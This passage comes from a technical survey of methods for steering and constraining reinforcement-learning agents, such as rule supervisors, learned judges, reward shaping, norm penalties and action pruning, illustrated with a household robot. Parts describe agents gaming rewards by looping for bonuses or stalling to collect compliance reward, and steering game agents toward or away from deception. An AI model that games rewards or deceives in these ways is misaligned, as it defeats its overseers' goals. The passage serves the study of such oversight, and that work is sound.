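Under the plain ban, the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and seldom had to process more than 50 rules and facts. Finding a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for a robot choosing between high-level actions.

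The supervisor stops the policy from choosing an action that breaks a rule, provided the facts and definitions are correct and a compliant action exists. Because it checks only the next action, it can let the agent reach a state where every available action breaks a rule. Whoever writes the rules must also foresee which ones could conflict and write the superiority relation.

### Rules that can only block

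*Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) removes the need for most priorities among rules by limiting what the rules can do. It addresses override rules, pieces of code that replace a neural network's decision in certain cases. Programmers often add these one at a time, and it becomes unclear which rule prevails when several apply.

In scenario-based modelling, each rule is a separate small program called a scenario. A scenario can monitor the network's inputs and outputs and block some of the outputs, but only the network can propose one. At each decision, the software takes the network's highest-scoring output that no scenario blocks, so the order of the scenarios doesn't matter. A scenario can force a particular output by blocking all the others.

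Two scenarios can still combine to block every action. Katz describes a network with two possible actions. The first scenario requires action 2 for certain inputs, so it blocks action 1. Another programmer, worried that the network will choose action 2 forever, adds a scenario that blocks it after three uses in a row. If the same inputs keep arriving, both actions end up blocked and the program stops. Each scenario works correctly alone, and a few short tests of the pair might miss the problem because it takes three rounds to appear.

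Verification software can search for such deadlocks each time someone adds a rule and return a sequence of inputs that causes one. The programmers then have to decide which rule to change. Some rules are designed so that they can't cause a deadlock alone. Katz's rule for DeepRM, a system that assigns computing resources to waiting jobs, stops it from choosing jobs that don't exist but never blocks the "pass" action. A household could likewise stop any rule from blocking the robot's safe default action.

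Successful verification guarantees that the modelled system always has an unblocked action, but not that the action is useful. Such scenarios also can't express a mild preference or transfer a fraction of one, so they would cover only the hard bans on a household's list.

### Written preferences and penalties

Languages for authorisation policies, which specify what an agent may or must do, make priorities part of the rules. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) extends one such language, AOPL. In AOPL, a strict rule always overrides a conflicting defeasible rule. If two defeasible rules conflict, the policy writer can add a statement such as `prefer(d1, d2)`, which makes d1 override d2 whenever d1's condition holds.

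In Tummala and Inclezan's driving example, one defeasible rule permits a car to proceed through a green light and another forbids it to speed. A preference statement gives the speeding rule priority. Without that statement, the policy would have two equally valid readings for a car approaching a green light too fast, one permitting it to go and one forbidding it. Tummala and Inclezan treat this ambiguity as a flaw in the policy, and tools for AOPL can detect it before the agent acts. AOPL doesn't automatically connect permissions with obligations, so a policy can also both require and forbid the same action. The policy's writer can add rules that link the two.

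Even a clear policy may leave no acceptable way to reach an urgent goal. Tummala and Inclezan therefore attach a penalty of one to three points to each prohibition or obligation, and their planner looks for the plan with the lowest penalties. Speeding by less than 10 miles per hour carries a penalty of one point, while failing to stop for pedestrians carries three. This distinguishes serious violations from minor ones, which the Pac-Man supervisor's count does not. But if the planner only adds up points, three minor speeding offences add up to the same penalty as failing to stop for pedestrians, so the researchers had to refine the scheme to prevent harm to people.

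Tummala and Inclezan's agent plans its whole route with logic and has no learned policy, so the experiments don't show how penalties would work with a reinforcement-learning agent. The approach also requires the most from the people who write the rules, who have to supply the preference statements and put a number on every violation. Tummala and Inclezan assign this job to experts in the field working with specialists in ethics. A family could rank a few kitchen rules without such help, but it would be unwise to have them guess the penalty for leaving a burner on.

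## Adjusting preferences with learned models when no rule can be written

Instructions such as "be less deceptive" and "move more gently" can't be written as rules because they don't name an action or give a condition that software could test. Whether a remark is deceptive depends on what the listener already knows, and what counts as gentle may differ between putting down a full cup and closing a drawer. People can still judge examples, either by labelling what a robot just did as right or wrong or by taking the controls and showing it something better. A model trained on these labels or demonstrations can score the agent's actions at run time. The software then combines the scores with the base policy's preferences, without changing the policy's weights.

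### Turning approvals into probabilities

The simplest version only counts labels and needs no trained model. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) considers a person who watches an agent and marks its actions "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods usually converted these marks into reward, so a designer had to decide how much reward to give for an approval. *Policy Shaping* instead treats each mark as evidence about whether the action was the right one.

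The calculation depends on the reliability of the feedback, C, which is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose C is 0.8 and, before any labels arrive, an action is as likely to be right as wrong. A wrong action then gets a "wrong" label 80 percent of the time, and a right action gets one 20 percent of the time. Each "wrong" label therefore divides the odds that the action is right by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each "right" label multiplies them by 4. Opposite labels cancel, so only the difference Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, affects the result:

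P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the person at breakfast has given "fetch milk" two more disapprovals than approvals, Δ is −2. The odds are 1:16 and the probability is 1/17, or 0.059. Actions without labels stay at 0.5. The software multiplies these numbers by the agent's own probabilities and renormalises:

| Action | Base policy | Probability of being right | Product | Renormalised |
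|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.105 |
| Pour cereal | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.537 |
| Tell the person what to do | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.268 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.089 |

A soft prohibition that cut milk by about 88 percent would give the same result. Here nobody had to choose the 88 percent, because it follows from the labels and the assumed reliability. That assumption has a large effect on what two disapprovals do:

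| Assumed reliability | Probability that milk is right | Milk after renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.059 | 0.105 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips and change nothing. At 1, a single net disapproval has the same effect as a mask, even if the person pressed the wrong button. The formula also treats every label as independent evidence, so if someone wrongly believes the milk has gone off and presses "wrong" five times, it counts one mistake five times.

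In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a variant that assumes only one action is right in each state. Disapproving of milk then also counts in favour of the other three actions, so milk would fall to 0.059 and cereal would rise to 0.565. The simpler formula suits a kitchen better, since pouring cereal and waiting may both be right.

Policy shaping was first used while an agent was still learning. Agents played small versions of Pac-Man and of Frogger, in which the player crosses a busy road, and a simulated teacher labelled their actions. With a correct label after every action, they learned much faster than agents using any of three other feedback methods. When the teacher labelled half the actions with 80 percent reliability, policy shaping still beat learning without feedback in both games, although one of the other methods did better in Pac-Man. Assuming the teacher was 55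 percent reliable when the true figure was 80 percent lost most of the benefit, while assuming 100 percent sped learning up. Other researchers later tried policy shaping with human teachers.

That last result is a poor guide for an agent with fixed weights, which can't discover from its own rewards that a label was mistaken, as a learning agent can. A mistaken label leaves its preference for fetching milk at 0.105 until someone changes the labels, so it is safer to underestimate their reliability than to overestimate it. Griffith and colleagues' agents also estimated the probability that each action was the best one, and multiplying two such estimates is the correct way to combine independent evidence. The 0.50 that a softmax gives to fetching milk is a preference rather than an estimate of that probability, so multiplying is only a convenient way to reweight it.

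### Multiplying compared with averaging

Software can also average the two sets of numbers. The judgements first have to sum to one, which makes them 0.038 for milk and 0.321 for each of the other actions. With equal weight on both sides, the two methods give quite different results:

| Action | Base policy | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.269 |
| Pour cereal | 0.30 | 0.537 | 0.310 |
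| Tell the person what to do | 0.15 | 0.268 | 0.235 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.089 | 0.185 |

Multiplying the base policy's probability by the judgement rules out any action for which either is zero. If the judgement for milk were zero, the product would be zero, whereas the average would still leave milk at 0.25, half of its original probability. Multiplication also cannot restore an action that the base policy puts at zero, however high the judgement. Averaging can, with the same benefits and risks as a transfer.

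The two methods also differ when the judge rates all four actions equally. Multiplication leaves the base policy unchanged, but averaging moves every probability towards 0.25, which makes the agent more random. This is why waiting rises from 0.05 to 0.185 in the table, although nobody approved of it. The added randomness matters for the largest test of this approach.

### Carrying judgements over to new states

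Counted labels apply only in the state where the person gave them. In Griffith and colleagues' tests, even Frogger on a six-by-six grid with four cars had more than 33,000 states, too many for anyone to label. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the table of counts with a neural network that learns from right-or-wrong feedback and estimates the feedback the person would give in unlabeled states.

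Descriptions in ordinary language can also help an agent apply a judgement from one situation to another. For example, "I am dodging the obstacle coming up beside me" is a good reason to move up on any map where something approaches from the side. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, trained a network to link such descriptions to states and actions on one Frogger map. The descriptions came from a program imitating a human teacher. They multiplied the network's probabilities by those of agents learning on three new maps, and these agents learned better than agents without the language. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, used 1,935 explanations written by online workers. Their system uses a weighted sum of the agent's own scores and those from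 a fixed advice network.

Both systems give the advice the most weight at the beginning and reduce that weight as the agent gains experience. Tasrin and colleagues' agent used only its own policy for the last 4,500 of 10,500 training episodes. A frozen policy doesn't learn from experience, so the advice can't be phased out in the same way, and the observer has to decide how much weight the learned judge should keep.

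### Steering agents in text games

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied a learned judge to agents that had finished training. They used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games in which the player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. The scenes are labelled for power-seeking and for behaviour such as deception, killing and stealing. They trained a separate Q-learning agent on each of ten games, with points as its only goal.

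They also trained a classifier for each kind of behaviour, or attribute, on scenes from other games. Given a scene and a possible action, the classifier outputs a logit for how likely the action is to show that attribute. To discourage deception, the software reverses the sign of the deception logits and applies a softmax across the available actions, so the least deceptive action gets the highest probability. It then takes a weighted average:

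p′(a) = (1 − α) × p(a) + α × q(a)

Here p comes from the agent's Q-values, q comes from the classifier, and α sets the classifier's weight. With several attributes, q is the unweighted average of their distributions.

Suppose an agent assigns lying to a guard a probability of 0.70, telling the truth 0.20 and leaving 0.10, while the classifier assigns them 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. With α at 0.5, the results are 0.375, 0.35 and 0.275, so lying is still the most likely action. Even if the classifier assigned lying a probability of 0, the result would be 0.35. Multiplying the original distributions and renormalizing would reduce lying to 0.19.

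The next table gives violations relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100, and points as a percentage of those available. Each steered agent targeted one attribute. The deception and killing columns come from the agents that targeted those attributes, and the other two columns are averages over several such agents.

| Agent | Points | Deception | Killing | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
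| Base agent | 29.7 | 142 | 162 | 162 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 79 | 101 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 65 | 50 | 95 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 98 | 102 | 106 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At equal weight, steering cut both deception and points by almost half. When the classifier had full control, the agent played no better than chance. The agent trained with a penalty kept nearly all its points and committed only slightly more violations in total than the steered agents, so retraining struck a better balance between points and violations when it was possible. However, steering reduced deception further and let the researchers choose a different target without retraining the agent.

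A control experiment changes how the fall in violations should be read. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the base agent towards bad behaviour:

| Setting | Deception, steered away | Deception, steered towards | All violations, away | All violations, towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 92 | 111 | 106 | 108 |
| α = 0.8 | 71 | 159 | 96 | 110 |

With α at 0.2, total violations fell from 162 to 106 when the classifier discouraged violations and to 108 when it encouraged them. Points fell to about 19 in both cases. Most of the improvement at that setting therefore can't come from the ethical judgements. The mixing probably made the agents choose more randomly, and a random player rarely completes the long sequences of bad acts that these games reward. The difference between discouraging and encouraging violations is a better measure of the classifier's effect. For deception, this difference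 grows from 19 at the low setting to 88 at the high one, which is good evidence that a learned classifier can control the attribute it targets. The effect on total violations is much weaker.

Attributes also affect one another. Killing, physical harm and stealing tended to rise and fall together, so discouraging one often reduced the others. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, so discouraging only killing may increase deception. This is probably because the games often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence.

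Targeting both attributes at once weakens the control over each. Discouraging deception and non-physical harm (such as bullying) together at equal weight gave scores of 88 and 98, compared with 79 and 89 when each was discouraged alone. Averaging two classifiers halves the influence of each, and the method has no way to make one attribute count for more than another.

The deception classifier found 85 percent of the deceptive choices, but its reported scores imply that only about 29 percent of the choices it flagged were deceptive. The unfairness classifier found 67 percent of the unfair choices, and hardly any of the choices it flagged were unfair. False alarms matter less here than they would for a ban, because the formula compares the actions within a scene and doesn't remove any. An agent with access to the true labels brought deception down to 34, so better classifiers could reduce it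 much further.

Ten games is also a small sample, and the base agent's behaviour varied greatly between them. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. The paper's last experiment shows why it matters who controls the settings. By encouraging violations in the agents trained with a penalty, the researchers raised deception from 98 to 162, more than undoing the effect of that training.

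### Keeping a preference from taking over the task

A person may want an agent to do something, but not as much as possible. For example, someone who likes a robot to pass the window on its way to the kitchen doesn't want it to stay at the window. *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) describes a method that reduces a preference's influence once the agent has satisfied it.

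The person scores whole recorded runs instead of single actions. The method reuses runs saved from the agent's original training, so the robot doesn't have to collect new ones. A network that reads sequences learns to predict the scores and to work out which actions earned them. Its output is a second set of Q-values, which measure how well each action serves the person's wishes. A softmax turns both sets into probabilities, and the software combines them with a square root:

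p′(a) = √(p_task(a) × p_person(a)) / total

Taking the square root of the product leaves the policy unchanged when the person's preferences match the robot's exactly. Without it, the breakfast robot's probability of choosing milk would rise from 0.50 to 0.68, because multiplying two identical sets of preferences squares every probability before renormalising. The veto still works, because the square root of zero is zero.

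Palattuparambil and colleagues prove a bound on how far the combined policy can depart from the task policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The bound is calculated from limits on how much the two sets of Q-values differ and how much the softmax temperatures differ. The guarantee is weakest when the person wants something very different from the task, which is when it would be most useful. It also covers only one decision at a time, so many small departures can still add up to keep the agent from finishing its task.

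This happened in a navigation game where the agent had to reach a target within 20 steps and the preference was to visit a particular region:

| Policy | Average steps in the preferred region | Share of runs reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.09 | 100% |
| Preference only | 6.55 | 1% |
| Fixed combination | 3.79 | 60% |
| Dynamic combination | 1.46 | 100% |

With the fixed combination, the agent kept returning to the preferred region. The dynamic version prevents this by changing the temperature of the person's policy. A high temperature makes that policy nearly uniform, so the task policy's ranking decides. The software keeps a running total, g, of how much the agent's actions have served the preference compared with the alternatives, and sets the temperature from it:

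temperature = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + exp(−(g − η))))

The threshold η sets how high a total is enough. In the navigation game, η was 0 and the temperature could range from 1 to 10. At a total of −3, the temperature is 1 and the preference strongly influences the agent. The temperature is 5 at a total of 0 and about 9.5 at a total of 3, so the agent returns to its task. If the total falls again, the preference regains its influence.

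The method also worked in a driving game. With the dynamic combination, the agent spent 25 to 30 of 50 steps in the lane the person preferred, depending on the threshold, compared with about 11 under the task policy. Its score was almost the same, and collisions did not clearly rise. In Pong, time in the preferred part of the screen rose from 8 to 56 percent, while the score fell from 0.57 to 0.48. For avoiding a region in the navigation game, the fixed combination worked as well as the dynamic one, because this preference never conflicts with the task for long and so needs no point at which the agent has done enough to satisfy it.

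A program supplied all the feedback by counting how often each of 2,000 runs met the preference. People would score fewer runs and make mistakes, and Palattuparambil and colleagues saw performance drop when they used fewer scored runs. The preferences they tested were also simple enough to write as rules, such as "prefer the third lane". These experiments are good evidence for the control on temperature, but they don't show that the method can learn a preference that nobody can put into words.

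### Steering continuous movements

For a preference such as "move more gently", there is no list of movements to reweight. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) steers a robot arm by adjusting each movement while the policy is generating it. The policy is a flow-matching model that learned from demonstrations, not from reward. It starts from random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a short sequence of arm commands.

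The training data come from moments when a person took over the arm. For each stretch of ten commands, the software asks the frozen policy what it would have done from the same starting point, and treats the person's commands as the better of the two. A preference model learns to give the better sequence a higher score F. The probability it assigns to the person's choice depends on the difference between the scores:

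P(person's commands are better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F_person − F_robot) / τ))

The constant τ sets how large a difference counts as clear. Ideally, the robot would then draw its movements from a reweighted version of the base policy:

p′(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(F(a) / β)

This is again multiplication, and it works like a permissive factor that the model sets separately for every possible movement. A smaller β gives the scores more weight. Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical, so Tang and colleagues approximate it. At each step of generation, the software estimates the finished movement and calculates the gradient of the score, the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. It then shifts the movement slightly in that direction.

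The tests covered four tasks in which a real arm had to insert a plug or connector, with 50 trials of each. The base policy succeeded in 69 percent of trials and the steered policy in 90.5 percent. Retraining the whole policy on the same takeovers gave 84.5 percent. Beyond the original demonstrations, each task used only 50 runs, with about two to five seconds of human control in each. Ten such runs raised success to 78.5 percent.

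Most of the difficulty was in limiting how strongly the model steered the arm. Two terms in the model's training keep its gradients small, one by penalising very large gradients and the other by penalising any gradient near expert demonstrations. At the same steering strength, success fell to 15 percent without the first term and to 5 percent without the second. Without both, the arm was too unstable to test until the researchers weakened the steering, and it then did no better than the base policy. A model can rank pairs of movements correctly and still steer the arm in a bad direction, because it learned to compare the movements in its data, and following its gradient takes the arm away from them.

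A simpler method avoids this risk by having the base policy generate five movements and carrying out the one with the highest score. This succeeded in 92 percent of trials, three more successes out of 200 than the gradient method. Every candidate is a movement the policy might have made anyway, so errors in the model can do less harm. The method can't help when all five candidates are bad, and generating five takes extra computation.

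When Tang and colleagues randomly reversed which movement in a pair counted as better, success fell to 63.5 percent, below the unsteered policy. A person who takes over carelessly could therefore make the robot perform worse. None of the four tasks involved gentleness. People will disagree more about whether an arm moved gently enough than about whether a plug is in its socket, which is easy to see.

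### What written rules do better

Like Haije's learned models, a classifier has no single line that an observer can read or edit to change one behaviour. But the software can log the judge's score for every action alongside the base policy's preferences, so an observer can see which decisions the judge changed. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that shows an agent's path through a game and marks the violations. It helps users find scenes where every option is a violation, and loops that keep an agent from progressing. Such records show that the judge gave a remark a high score for deception, but not what in the remark produced that score. If the score is wrong, someone has to collect more examples and retrain the judge.

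Unlike a conditional rule, a learned judge scores every decision, including the many unrelated to the request. One way to limit this is Tang and colleagues' second training term, which trains the model to leave demonstrated movements alone. An observer can also write a condition for when the judge applies. In "Move gently while someone is holding the other end", "gently" needs a learned model, but a sensor can detect whether someone is holding the other end. When no one is, the robot moves as its base policy prefers.

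Accuracy is harder to achieve in unfamiliar situations. Mujtaba and colleagues tested their classifiers on games that were not in the training data, so the test covered new stories but not a new kind of task. Tang and colleagues trained and tested a separate model for each of their four tasks. Saunders and colleagues had already shown, with their learned Blocker, how a judge can fail when an agent reaches situations unlike the judge's training examples. Rules can also fail in new situations, but people can often foresee how by reading them, whereas a learned judge may give a confident score with no sign that anything is wrong.

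One precaution is to measure how far the current state is from the judge's training data and give the judge less weight as the distance grows. If the preference is only about style, the robot can then fall back on its base policy. If the judge is there to prevent injuries, an unfamiliar state is a reason to stop or ask for help.

A household should still write exact limits as hard bans. These are applied last, so a ban on reaching across a lit burner would block even a slow reach that a model for gentle movement scored highly.

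## Adjusting an agent that is still learning

In all the methods so far, the agent's weights stay fixed while the observer changes its preferences. If the agent keeps training, an adjustment also changes its future policy, because it affects which actions the agent takes and therefore which results it learns from. Suppose an observer bans the robot from fetching milk for a month, and the robot practises pouring cereal every morning instead. Its score for milk may go out of date, or may drift because training on other actions changes weights that all the actions share. When the observer deletes the ban, the preference for milk may not return to 0.50.

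An observer may also want to change what the robot learns, either by altering its reward or by turning corrections into training examples.

### Extra reward that leaves the goal alone

A robot that earns reward only when the milk reaches the table may try for a long time before it earns anything. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but badly chosen ones can become more attractive than the goal.

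Suppose the floor is divided into cells, and delivering the milk takes ten steps and gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay, so delivery on the tenth step is worth 10 × 0.9⁹, or 3.87. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering the cell in front of the fridge, which the robot reaches on its first step. Passing through the cell and delivering the milk now earns 4.87. Stepping out of the cell and back in forever earns the bonus every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so this is the best policy under the new reward.

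Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures in reward shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential. A potential φ is a function that gives every state a number. The agent's extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. By the theorem, adding F to the reward does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks.

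In the example, the designer could give the fridge cell a potential of 1 and every other cell 0. Entering the cell then gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Leaving it gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The total reward for the loop is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and delivering the milk is worth 3.87 again.

The same cancellation happens on every path. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted extra rewards add up to:

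γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀) + γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁) + γ³φ(s₃) − γ²φ(s₂) + … = −φ(s₀)

Each state's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the robot's choices cannot affect it. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. If the task can end, the final state needs a potential of zero, since the robot never leaves it and its potential would not cancel.

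*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change not based on a potential can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use a plain bonus safely, but one who doesn't should use a potential. The paper shows how to construct potentials from the distance to the goal or from a list of subgoals.

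Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with each state's potential added to its Q-values. Potential-based shaping can therefore make the agent learn faster, but it does not change the optimal policy.

Because of that guarantee, potentials can't enforce a wish that conflicts with the original reward. If fetching milk earns the robot the most reward, it will still do so after any amount of potential-based shaping. An observer who wants the robot to stop permanently has to change the goal, for example with a penalty that the robot can't earn back.

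### Why penalties work slowly

A penalty changes behaviour only after the agent has experienced it, whereas a ban at run time takes effect at the next decision. For example, suppose a robot updates its Q-values after each action and always picks the action with the highest value. Its Q-value is 8 for fetching milk and 7 for pouring cereal. The designer adds a penalty of 3 for fetching milk, so the correct value is now 5. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the correct value, the estimate falls to 7.70, 7.43, 7.19 and then 6.97. The robot therefore fetches the milk four more times before it switches to cereal. With a penalty of 1.5, it would fetch the milk eleven times before switching.

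Withdrawing the penalty takes even longer to have an effect. The estimate for milk stays at 6.97 until the robot tries milk again, and because cereal now ranks higher, it will do that only when it explores.

Changing the reward is still the right method when the wish is permanent and the agent has to plan around it. In the Pac-Man experiments with a normative supervisor, the agent sometimes stood still because its policy led towards cells that the supervisor then blocked. An agent trained with penalties for those cells could learn a different route. Changing the reward also suits wishes about outcomes that depend on many actions, such as using less electricity over a week, where no single action needs to be banned.

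### Penalties for breaking a norm

A restraining bolt gives a learning agent extra reward for following a rule. It is named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. De Giacomo and colleagues designed it for rules about sequences of events, such as "reach the market before sunset". Software turns each rule into an automaton, a small table that tracks which relevant events have happened. The agent's state includes its current position in that table, so the agent can learn to follow the rule with ordinary Q-learning.

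In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that rewarding compliance can make an agent stall. Most norms are conditional. An agent complies with "don't cut wood when you are at a tree" at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect more reward by making the task last longer.

In their example, a merchant starts in a dangerous area and can collect ore and wood on its way to market. It receives a reward of 50 for collecting each item and 100 for unloading it there. A rule forbids cutting wood, and the merchant receives a reward r for every step in which it complies. With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to exceed 103.14 to make leaving the wood worthwhile. But the merchant can stay in the dangerous area for 15 steps, trying and failing to escape and collecting r each time, until it receives a penalty of 50 for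 the damage. Going to market is better than this only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r satisfies both conditions.

Neufeld and colleagues reverse the scheme and charge the agent when it breaks a norm. In the same case, a merchant that stays among the bandits now gains nothing from it, so there is no upper limit on r, and any penalty above 103.14 produces the intended behaviour. They tested this version in a larger map with three sets of norms:

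| Norms | Penalty | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up the cargo | 5 for entering, 120 for keeping the cargo | Gave up its cargo in the area it had to cross and avoided the next one |
| Don't cut wood, unless carrying none | 100, cancelled by a reward of 100 when the exception applies | Cut wood exactly once |
| Reach the market before sunset | 50 | Took a shorter, less profitable route |

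The first row depends on resetting the automaton after each violation, so that every new violation counts. The original version would have counted the norm as broken for good once the merchant entered one dangerous area, so entering a second would have made no difference. The permission in the second row works by cancelling out the penalty.

The results come from one grid-world game, and the researchers found the size of each penalty by trial and error. A penalty also makes breaking the norm less rewarding without ruling it out. If the penalty were 90 in the small case, the merchant would still cut the wood.

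### One interface for bans and rewards

The same piece of software can both ban actions and change rewards. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol program that sits between the agent and its environment. Everything the agent receives and sends passes through this program, so a person can change the states the agent observes, the rewards it gets or the actions that reach the environment. The program treats the agent as a black box and works with any learning algorithm.

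To shape rewards, the program adds a number to each reward before passing it on. It can reproduce any shaping function this way, including potentials that change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that these potentials also preserve the optimal policy. Sheidlower and colleagues changed the state instead of the reward, showing a robot arm a familiar state in place of the real one, but the arm's policy was fixed.

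Action pruning takes four steps:

1. The agent picks an action.
2. The program checks whether the person has marked that action as forbidden in this state.
3. If so, the program doesn't send the action to the environment. It tells the agent that the state hasn't changed and that the reward was very low.
4. The agent learns from this and picks again.

In an example where stepping into lava gives a reward of −200, pruning keeps an agent that tries to do so where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or less. The agent can't tell whether a person or the environment produced that result. The low reward gives it a reason to avoid the lava even when nobody is checking, whereas an action mask would have taught it nothing about the step. But the low reward also changes the agent's weights, so pruning is a poor way to enforce a ban that the observer expects to lift soon.

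Abel and colleagues show how to prune actions safely even when the person deciding what to prune may be wrong about which actions are good. Suppose the person's estimates of the Q-values are never off by more than β. The program keeps every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest and prunes the rest. This always keeps the best action, because at worst its estimate is β too low and another action's is β too high.

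If the estimates are 8 for milk, 7 for cereal, 5 for telling and 2 for waiting, and β is 1, the program keeps milk and cereal and prunes the other two. It has to keep cereal because the true values might be 7 for milk and 8 for cereal.

The proof also shows that no surviving action is more than 4β worse than the best one. This bound assumes that the agent acts perfectly after that one choice. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is ten times as much when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The stated theorem is therefore too strong, because it applies the 4β bound to the agent's whole policy.

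Abel and colleagues tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, where they added a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. Over 400,000 actions, an unassisted agent's total score was about five times worse than that of an agent whose fast movements were blocked. By the end, the two were playing almost equally well, so the main benefit was avoiding penalties during learning. In a taxi game, blocking drop-offs at the wrong place also sped up learning for two quite different algorithms. A program did all the blocking in both tests. Abel and colleagues proposed training a classifier to take over the blocking from a person, which Saunders and colleagues later tried with Human Intervention RL.

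### Which action the agent learns from

When an adjustment changes the robot's choice, the action the robot carries out differs from the one the policy chose. What the agent eventually learns depends on which of these two actions its algorithm uses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this with a modified-action Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. They add a function that gives the probability that the agent carries out each action, given its state and its policy. Such a function can describe a mask, a transfer or a jammed gripper.

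Suppose a robot has to choose between going to the fridge and going to the cupboard. At the cupboard it can pour cereal, worth 7. At the fridge it can fetch milk, worth 10, but on 80 percent of mornings a rule replaces fetching milk with waiting, which is worth 2. The robot's state doesn't include whether the rule is active. With a discount factor of 0.9, cereal is worth 6.3 from where the robot stands. The value of going to the fridge depends on the algorithm:

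| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Value of the fridge | The robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest Q-value | 9 | Fridge |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one the policy chooses | 9 | Fridge |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the robot carries out | 3.24 | Cupboard |

All three algorithms learn Q-values, but they make different assumptions about the next action. Q-learning assumes the best one, so it uses a value of 10 for the fridge even though the rule usually prevents the robot from fetching milk. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be optimal if there were no adjustment. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action chosen by the agent's own policy, before the rule changes it. As that policy comes to choose its top-ranked action, Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning.

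Empirical Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, so the fridge's value averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, or 3.24 after discounting. It accounts for adjustments at later steps but ignores any at the current step. If the robot were already at the fridge, it would still rank milk first, because milk is worth 10 whenever the robot gets to fetch it. Empirical Sarsa also has no stable solution in some environments, and the proof of convergence applies only where one exists.

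Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that collect more reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. Their objective is therefore the best policy given the adjustment. In the fridge example, choosing milk would be worth 3.6 under such a method, so it would favour yoghurt if yoghurt was worth 5 and no rule affected it.

An observer who wants a temporary rule to leave the underlying policy unchanged should therefore choose Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa. If the rule is permanent, a robot using these algorithms wastes effort, because it keeps walking to a fridge where it mostly waits.

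The proofs assume that the agent stores its values in a table and carries out every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent ban breaks the second assumption, since the agent never carries out the banned action. Random exploration doesn't help if the ban also covers randomly chosen actions. The value of a banned action then reflects whatever the agent learned before the ban.

All these results also assume that the log records the action the robot carried out. If the log instead records "fetch milk" on mornings when the robot waited, Q-learning attributes the outcome to trying to fetch milk, and its value for milk settles at 3.6. The agent therefore learns as if the rule were part of the environment. This is a mistake when a guest has asked for no milk this week, because the robot will underrate milk after the guest leaves. But logging the intended action is right when the gripper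 drops the carton four times out of five, since the robot should learn that trying to fetch milk seldom works.

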